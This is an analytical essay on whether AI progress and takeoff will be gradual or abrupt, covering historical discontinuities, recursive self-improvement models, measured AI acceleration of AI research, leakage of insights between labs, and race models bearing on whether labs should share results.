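Guns fit Christiano's pattern better than planes do. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that the fifteenth-century arquebus did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but was slower and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles followed over centuries. The essay attributes most exceptions to the pattern either to few people trying, as with early flight, or to physics that allows no useful halfway stage, as with a nuclear chain reaction.

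AI no longer fits the first exception, because the field attracts enormous investment and several companies sell rival models. Incomplete systems are also useful. Language models without continual learning already write code and help with research, so developers are paid to fill in the intermediate steps. This supports Christiano's premises, but it doesn't rule out a threshold further on.

The record since 2021 can't easily settle the matter, because Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected fairly steady progress for a while and disagreed mainly about what would follow. They did find one prediction they disagreed on, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance and Christiano gave it 8 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, but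 the question is only loosely connected with takeoff.

### How often does technology jump?

The research group AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. If a record normally rises by one point a year and a new machine raises it by 20, that is roughly a 20-year discontinuity. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a 2007 jump in computer chess that equaled a little over five years of progress.

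The group had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress on measures that people cared about. It left out measures that start at zero, since the first scooter of any brand is an infinite jump in the number of those scooters. It found no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely near AGI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, but it considered the question open.

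AI Impacts later examined 38 historical trends and found ten events with large, well-supported discontinuities. The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so their results don't give a rate for technology as a whole. One forecaster tried to sample technologies without this bias and estimated that about 24 percent had a discontinuity. Rohin Shah thought a figure around 5 percent was more suitable for AI, because AI had no obvious equivalent of nuclear physics, researchers had already worked on it for 60 years, and a jump near human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point.

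Some of the ten events mattered less than their size suggests. The Paris Gun, which Germany built in the First World War, fired shells to about six times the greatest height any human-made object had previously reached, but it had little military value. Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but they brought no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

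Other jumps came when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Planes had been improving for 16 years when one first crossed the Atlantic nonstop, in 1919. That flight sharply cut the record for the fastest crossing, because any plane with enough range was already much faster than a ship. An AI could cross a similar threshold without a new insight if gradual improvement made it reliable enough for long projects.

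The argument for a fast takeoff that depends most on lumpiness is that intelligence might be one simple algorithm. If so, finding it could produce most of the progress in one step. AI Impacts answers that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are still rare. That record is a reasonable starting point, but it provides little evidence about an invention as broad as intelligence. The group says it would find the argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

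Another argument for a jump is that a system can replace a person at a job only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at most parts. By the time a self-driving car is safe in all conditions, it might already be much better than any driver at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts points out that a technology rarely has to replace people all at once. People can supply an ability that an AI lacks, so the AI and its users together improve gradually. Laboratories now use AI agents in research this way.

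But a smooth trend doesn't show that the insights behind it were small. Astral Codex Ten reports that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text. A reader objected that such trends consist of many S-shaped curves that each flatten out, so the trend continues only if someone finds the next method in time. The transformer was a very large insight, and it helped keep a fairly smooth trend going.

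A smooth trend can also have abrupt effects. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Anyone who knew the right measure would see steady growth, but nobody knows in advance which point on the curve matters.

### When improvements lead to more improvements

Recursive self-improvement could make takeoff fast even if every insight is small. But each improvement must lead to enough further improvement, a condition that also applied to EURISKO's heuristics. Yudkowsky's post "Recursion, Magic" (25 November 2008) illustrates this condition with an optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster and can also be run on its own code.

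A compiler can usually speed itself up only once. The first pass makes it faster without changing what it does, so a second pass produces the same result. But suppose the compiler normally runs out of time before trying every optimization. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, it can try more optimizations on the second pass and become 24 percent faster than the original. The third pass brings the gain to 24.8 percent, and further passes never take it above 25 percent.

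Each gain here produces only a fifth as much further gain. If the first gain is g and each gain produces k times as much again, the total is

g + gk + gk² + … = g / (1 − k),

as long as k is below 1. With g at 20 percent and k at 0.2, that comes to 25 percent. If k is 0.9, the total is ten times the first gain, and if k is 0.99, it is a hundred times. At 1 or above there is no limit.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's computer tools also fell short of this threshold, and guessed that they made people about 10 percent better at some kinds of work. Hanson thought that figure was far too low for modern office workers. He also asked why only changes to a mind's architecture should count as recursive, since many innovations make further innovation easier. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how much of the gain goes into making still better tools. A spreadsheet, for example, may make an accountant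 far more productive without making anyone better at designing computers.

In the 2021 debate, Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback doesn't work so gradually, giving the example of a nuclear reactor, which behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001.

The formula supports part of each side's argument. As Yudkowsky said, when k is close to 1, a small increase in k produces an enormous increase in the total. But the total would first pass through tenfold and hundredfold increases, which people would notice if k rose slowly enough. The answer therefore depends on how quickly k rises, and a single large insight could raise it in one step. If k rises gradually, AI also speeds up research before it reaches human level, so a smooth takeoff may begin sooner than an abrupt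 one.

### Better algorithms on the same computers

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace k with quantities that researchers can try to measure. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without more people or compute. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1:

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI ability) > 1.

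The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate the last number at about 6.5. For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, the middle number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

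The researchers estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9 percent a point. The researchers think the staff's estimate is probably too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

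Despite the gap between 9 and 15 percent, the available data can't show with any confidence which side of the threshold AI is on. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as the benchmark study described earlier found, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9 percent. But research effort may now be growing much faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again.

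The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor on any computer, which the experiments on transformers contradict. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite extreme,

C = min(A, T) · T,

where C is AI ability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 100 and A is 25, ability is 2,500. Doubling A twice raises ability to 10,000, and further improvements to A then add nothing. Research could run 50 times faster at that point without making the AI any more capable.

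The unused ideas could still make progress jump later, when bigger computers arrive. If developers doubled T to 200 and already had algorithms good enough to use it, ability would rise fourfold, to 40,000.

This model is deliberately extreme, and Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt its pessimistic conclusion. Researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. An AI that had to improve itself on a fixed stock of chips could look for different ideas, as university labs with small budgets already do. In the experiments described earlier, most of the smaller improvements gave about the same percentage saving at every size. Self-improvement on fixed hardware might therefore depend more on many small insights than on another insight like the transformer.

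### How much AI speeds up AI research today

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much. People still set priorities and chose which results to pursue.

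OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports uneven results, with agents succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failing at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

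Doubling the success rate in seven months is rapid improvement, but it doesn't make research twice as fast. Even if agents did 46 percent of all research work instantly, people would still need 54 percent of the original time for the rest, so research would be about 1.9 times as fast. Checking and redoing the tasks that agents fail at also takes time.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, and AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

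The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports a different view from Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind. In an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks.

The two statements may not conflict. Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" very broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, for example, includes cases where people still do almost all the work. AI could help with many steps of developing a model without greatly shortening the whole process. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview. But frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can divide the same improvement among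 more models. Google examined the whole research process in its report, so the report is the better evidence for the period it covers.

### Which insights automation would supply first

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. It should therefore improve the software that runs models sooner than it improves their architecture, which fits what automated searches have found so far. OpenAI's figures fit less well, because agents usually failed at the complex tasks even though code for running models is fairly easy to test. A quick test lets an agent try many times, but the agent must still be able to produce something that works.

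Progress of this kind may come in spurts. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, improvements can make it at most twice as fast. One part of a process can also limit the whole. If two steps each account for half the cost of training and AI nearly eliminates the cost of one, the total falls by only about half. Further progress then depends on the other step.

Agents also seem to run out of easy improvements quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which agents tried to speed up the NanoGPT training program. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up, and extra spending on them kept producing gains for longer.

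AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that coding will be fully automated before research taste, the ability to choose good directions and learn from experiments. Once coding is automated, speeding it up further helps less and less because compute for experiments limits progress. A very fast takeoff then requires AI's research taste to improve faster than new ideas become harder to find. The model's simulations range from a takeoff that lasts a few months to one that stalls until developers get more compute. With one forecaster's settings, the model gives a 26 percent chance that AI will go from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year.

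AI's research taste may already be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. But choosing well between possible next steps is easier than inventing a new approach, which models still struggled to do in Epoch's tests.

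The first insights from automation will therefore probably be small efficiency gains and new combinations of known methods. If those are most of what AGI still needs, takeoff could be smooth and very fast. If AGI also needs a broad new idea that agents are bad at finding, agents will improve everything else first. That would satisfy the second premise of the missing-piece argument. The more they improved everything else before someone found the idea, the larger the resulting jump would be.

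## How does lumpiness bear on one lab's lead and on sharing?

At Jane Street in 2011, Hanson used thirty insights to illustrate why a small team rarely gets far ahead, a point he had made about Engelbart in *Friendly Teams* (2008). If your team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, and they have thirty that yours lacks, your overall lead may be small. But if only one insight matters, it's more likely that one team will have it at some point while the others don't.

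Hanson also doubted that teams could keep their insights to themselves. He said firms in every industry try to keep secrets but "they fail and things leak out". Insights can leak through publication, staff moves, copying or theft. Yudkowsky answered that a firm can keep secrets if it spends a bit more money, and gave the National Security Agency as an example. Hanson asked why firms don't do this more often.

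Yudkowsky also imagined a team that keeps five insights secret while the rest of the industry publishes ten. The team then has fifteen insights to everyone else's ten, so it leads even if no single insight is large. Hanson's comparison of thirty against thirty assumes that both sides are equally secretive. Yudkowsky said he preferred more secrecy in general, because it favors small, concentrated groups and made him feel "slightly better about the outcome".

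They agreed that if AI improves faster while everything else stays the same, one project is more likely to pull ahead. Hanson stressed that the speed of improvement has to be compared with how fast improvements spread. If AI gets 1 percent better every day and everyone shares each improvement, the whole world advances together. But if one group doubles its AI's power with no outside help, the advance is local to that group.

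### What makes competitors' results vary

In November 2008, Hanson had imagined several firms designing the next lawnmower or cell phone, and asked what would make the best product much better than the others. Quality varies more if the design is lumpy, meaning it depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks reduce the variation because rivals copy the best product, and shared standards make leaked information easier to understand and use. Firms that need inputs from each other also stay closer together, since a winner's suppliers share in its gains.

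Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while success in farming and industry was much less one-sided. Hanson attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily by the time of farming and industry.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added others. Competitors vary more if they are built differently, and they share less if they are trying to be "the first to reach the Holy Grail" than if they expect smooth payoffs. This suggests that believing in lumpiness could produce some of the same effects as lumpiness itself, because laboratories that expect one discovery to decide everything have a reason to hide all their work. Their small insights would then leak more slowly too.

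### How large would the lead be?

Suppose two equally capable laboratories are looking for k insights of equal value. Each has an even chance of finding any given insight first, and neither shares. Every discovery then moves the gap between them by 1/k of the total, in one direction or the other. Random steps partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum (its standard deviation) is √k steps. The typical gap is therefore

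√k × 1/k = 1/√k

of the total. For Hanson's sixty insights this is 13 percent, or roughly 34 insights against 26.

The table applies the formula to insights that together make training a thousand times more efficient, with the gap measured on a log scale:

| Number of equal insights | Typical gap | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,000-fold |
| 4 | 50% | 32-fold |
| 60 | 13% | 2.4-fold |
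| 1,000 | 3% | 1.2-fold |

The formula fails when the insights are very unequal. If the first accounts for a share w₁ of the total, the second for w₂ and so on, the typical gap is

√(w₁² + w₂² + …).

Squaring the shares makes the small ones almost disappear, so whichever laboratory finds the largest insight usually leads. In the reconstruction of progress since the LSTM, the transformer accounted for 72 percent of the gain and Chinchilla scaling for 16 percent. If chance had divided those ideas and the smaller ones between two secretive laboratories, the typical gap would have been about 74 percent, slightly more than for two equal insights. The speedrun's nearly one hundred improvements give a typical gap of about 33 percent, the same as for nine equal insights, because the gain from n-gram hints is so large. Under the power law behind the 80/20 rule, a hundred times as many insights would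 cut the gap by less than half, whereas the simple formula predicts a tenfold cut.

The laboratories may also be unequal. If one has a 60 percent chance of finding each insight first, it will on average find 60 percent of them and its rival the other 40 percent, a lead of 20 percent of the total however many there are. With sixty insights, luck can easily shift this lead by 13 percentage points. With a thousand, it typically shifts it by only 3. So if there are many small insights, a weaker laboratory is less likely to fall far behind through bad luck, but it can still fall behind a rival with more researchers and computing power.

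Leakage limits how long a lead lasts. Suppose the two labs together find ten equal insights a month, and each insight leaks after six months. Sixty insights are then secret at any time, and one lab typically holds about eight more of them than the other, which is less than one month's discoveries. A single decisive insight would instead give its owner the entire advantage for six months, which could be a long time during a fast takeoff. If AI made the leader's research 50 times faster and leaks still took six months, the leader would make 25 years of progress at the old pace before the insight leaked.

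At Jane Street, Yudkowsky and Hanson discussed whether a small lead matters commercially. Yudkowsky described Carl Shulman's argument that a firm whose brain emulations ran 10 percent faster would take the whole market. But he also remembered a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, and the worst took ten years to go out of business. Hanson said being 10 percent better at one thing is not usually a huge advantage. Yudkowsky conceded this, "but only because the market is inefficient".

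### When a laboratory needs its rivals' results

A laboratory that has only half of the sixty insights still gets half the gain on a log scale, or 32-fold out of a possible thousandfold, if each insight works on its own, but it gets nothing until it has the other thirty if they work only together. Knowing that something works can save a long search, and if rediscovering an insight takes a tenth as much work as discovering it, finding the thirty missing insights takes as much work as discovering three new ones.

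Labs depend on each other most when no one holds all the pieces, each piece is useless without the others, and rediscovering them takes a lot of resources. Most of the small improvements to transformers are useful without the others, since the network still works when any one of them is missing.

Google's transformer combined three techniques that other groups had published: attention, from a group around Yoshua Bengio in Montreal; residual connections, from Microsoft; and a form of normalization, from the University of Toronto. If each group had kept its technique secret, Google would have had to rediscover all three, and might not have known which ones to look for. So an insight large enough to give one laboratory a decisive lead can still depend on results from several others.

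Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT model within a year. DeepMind also published Chinchilla scaling. These are the two largest steps in the reconstruction, but because neither lab tried to keep its discovery secret, we can learn little from them about how long a lab could do so.

### Can AIs exchange what they know?

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that AIs of different designs would have great difficulty trading what they had learned, which gave him another reason to expect a local takeoff. If two of them saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concepts about it, their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. An AI would usually find it easier to learn from examples again than to import another's knowledge.

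Hanson replied that new technologies begin in a wide variety of forms and then converge on standards, after which groups that share improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch. He also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby was getting raw data. Hanson said it was, but that babies also inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for. He said an AI would need big chunks of what humans already know.

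Designs did converge, as Hanson expected, but a shared design isn't enough to combine what two networks have learned. Suppose two networks each have one artificial neuron that responds to color and one that responds to shape, but in opposite positions. Averaging the networks' corresponding numbers mixes color with shape in both positions and ruins both neurons. Two large networks that start training from different random numbers have this problem throughout.

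Merging works much better when the networks have a common origin. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one trained model several times with different settings and averaged the resulting models. The averaged model often did better than the best single version and took no more computation to run. Other researchers have merged language models similarly. Yudkowsky was therefore right that separately trained networks don't share an internal language, though he had expected exchange to be hard even between AIs of the same design.

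Distillation gets around the problem because a smaller or weaker model learns from another model's outputs without using its internal numbers, so the two can have different designs. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly by reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 percent of the problems on a 2024 US mathematics exam. A model of the same size solved 72.6 percent after learning from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared largely with its stronger model R1, and training it this way cost less.

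This supports Hanson on the practical question, since text turned out to be a common format for trading content. But distillation mainly helps followers. A lab that copies a rival's answers may gain much of the rival's skill without learning how to produce the next advance.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning training is a good test of whether insights leak between labs, because it was a large step and OpenAI didn't publish its method. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, it said that results improved with more training and more thinking time, but it gave few details of the reinforcement learning behind them. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, since rivals could have trained their own models on the full version.

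DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025, along with its weights and a paper on the method. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same mathematics exam, against 79.2 percent for the full version of o1. Epoch AI's research index *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Alibaba, Google and the Chinese startup Moonshot AI also released reasoning models over roughly the same period.

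It is less clear how much of this was leakage. DeepSeek had published its main reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, before o1 appeared. An early version of R1 learned without any worked examples of reasoning, and its score on the exam rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. But OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained answers from those models.

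OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning could produce long, useful reasoning may have been the most valuable information to reach other laboratories. They then knew the approach was worth a large investment and no longer had to pick it out from many possibilities.

Four months also understates OpenAI's lead. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI's Q* project could solve some mathematical problems. That project later led to OpenAI's reasoning models. Counting from that report, rivals took at least 14 months to catch up. OpenAI had also announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, a month before R1 came out. The episode therefore supports both Yudkowsky's claim that large insights remained and Hanson's claim that teams can't keep such insights to themselves for long, at least when they sell a product based on them.

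### How much proprietary advantage is left?

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tried to explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed whatever these factors didn't explain to the individual model.

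Differences between developers explained about 14 percent of the variation in scores. The most efficient large developers, Microsoft and Nvidia, got about 60 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. But at the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared improvements in method were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Within companies, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th, after accounting for release date and compute.

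These results suggest that a leading laboratory's advantage comes mostly from computing power, which spreads to rivals much less easily than an idea. But the evidence about the leaders' secret methods is weak. Mertens and colleagues estimate that OpenAI was about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true advantage could be zero. They also relied on outside estimates of compute for large proprietary models, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 operations. If the true figure was a tenth of that, OpenAI's methods were ten times as efficient as the study implies. Kaplan's remark that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models makes this a real possibility. The team got similar results without these models, but leaving them out removes many of the companies with the most secrets.

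Some of the efficiency below the frontier may come from copying. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that OpenAI's models generated. In the study, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached that score with the least compute. Nvidia made it by trimming a model with 15 billion parameters and training the smaller network to imitate the original. The study's compute figure appears to cover only that last stage.

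Advantages can also come from the software around a model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, studied scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools, manage its memory and let it work as an agent. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100, roughly equal to two years of falling prices. But a scaffold that helped one model could hurt another. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the better of two models had only about a 58 percent chance of staying ahead when the scaffold changed.

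This is the kind of structural difference that Yudkowsky added to Hanson's list. If an improvement fits only one company's model, a rival gains less by stealing it. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside its scaffold, Claude Code, and adjust each to suit the other. Someone accidentally leaked that scaffold in March 2026, but without Claude's weights a rival would get only part of the benefit. The study can't show that this joint tuning already gives Anthropic an edge, because its data cover few general-purpose scaffolds and some of the specialized ones may have been tuned too closely to the tests.

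### How far behind are open models?

Others can directly copy a model whose weights are released, so how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones roughly measures how fast capabilities spread. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the period since January 2026, it put the lag at four months, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

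The lag is longer for some abilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, was six to seven months behind the frontier. On a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months.

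If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a four-month lag amounts to about a 1.8-fold difference in efficiency, and a seven-month lag to about 2.8-fold. We would expect lags of this size from many small insights, but a few large insights that leak within months could produce them too, so the lags don't show which kind of insight the leaders have. The lags also compare only released models, so a laboratory that uses its best model internally for several months before selling it is further ahead than they suggest.

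Laboratories have become more secretive since the transformer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategic papers on generative AI by six months. That delay is about as long as the current lag. It would matter little for a minor improvement, but more for an advance like the transformer. Fogelson and colleagues note that secrecy could slow smaller developers, although they would keep improving as long as some methods still spread.

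Whether smaller developers catch up also depends on what we measure. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that better hardware and shared methods multiply the effective compute of a developer with a fixed budget by about 3.8 each year. A frontier laboratory also triples its investment each year, so its effective compute grows about 11-fold. The smaller developer then needs about 3.6 years to make the progress that the frontier makes in two. On a fixed test, both eventually approach 100 percent and the gap disappears. On tasks with many steps, the gap can remain large. If one model fails at 1 percent of steps and another at 0.1 percent, the first has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has the same chance on a task of about 693. In a contest where only the best model wins, a very small gap could decide the result.

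### Should laboratories share their results?

Hanson wrote in 2008 that anyone who fears domination by a single competitor should want more leaks, shared standards, and anything else that reduces the differences between competitors. He added that someone who cares mainly about how good the winner is should want the opposite. Yudkowsky's preference for secrecy makes most sense if a careful group is likely to be ahead, because secrecy would protect a reckless leader just as well.

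In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, Nick Bostrom argued that openness would probably be beneficial in the short and medium term, because more people could use and improve the technology. He thought it would also make a small group less likely to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. But sharing code, science and perhaps information about capabilities could leave several projects almost level just as AI becomes dangerous. The leader might then be unable to slow down for safety without being overtaken. Bostrom was more favorable to openness about safety methods and each project's goals.

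Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modeled such a race in 2013. Each laboratory has a randomly drawn ability and chooses how much safety to build in. Safety slows it down, so the laboratory with the highest ability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of causing no disaster. *Superintelligence 28*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, explains that laboratories in such a race have a reason to take precautions because the winner also benefits from avoiding a disaster.

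Two hypothetical laboratories have abilities between 0 and 1, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither knows anyone's ability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both know all the abilities, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other laboratory could win by cutting its own safety. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. Knowing the abilities makes the leader safer only if its lead is greater than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

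In this model, many small insights are dangerous because they keep the labs close together, while one large secret insight gives its owner time to be careful. But the model assumes that the winner takes everything, which is most plausible when one insight gives a huge advantage and less so when sixty insights leave the labs almost level. With small leads, the second lab could still sell a useful product, so both would have less reason to take risks. A close race and a winner who takes everything fit together best if takeoff is so fast that even a small lead becomes decisive.

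The case for pooling is that laboratories could stop racing and combine what they know. In the version of the model where no laboratory knows its own or its rivals' abilities, five fully hostile laboratories choose a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Merging them into two would cut it to 50 percent. Pooling would help most when the missing pieces are spread among laboratories and work only in combination. OpenAI made a limited commitment of this kind in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to building AGI first.

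Pooling has serious drawbacks, however. One combined project would have no close rival to expose its mistakes, and whoever controlled it could gain enormous power. Competing companies and governments would also have to trust each other not to hold back their best ideas, and they would be most tempted to do so when one idea is worth more than all the others.

Bostrom's distinction suggests a compromise in which labs share safety research and keep secret the methods that make AI more capable. But the same discovery often improves both safety and capability. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make AI safer, and it then helped turn language models into ChatGPT.
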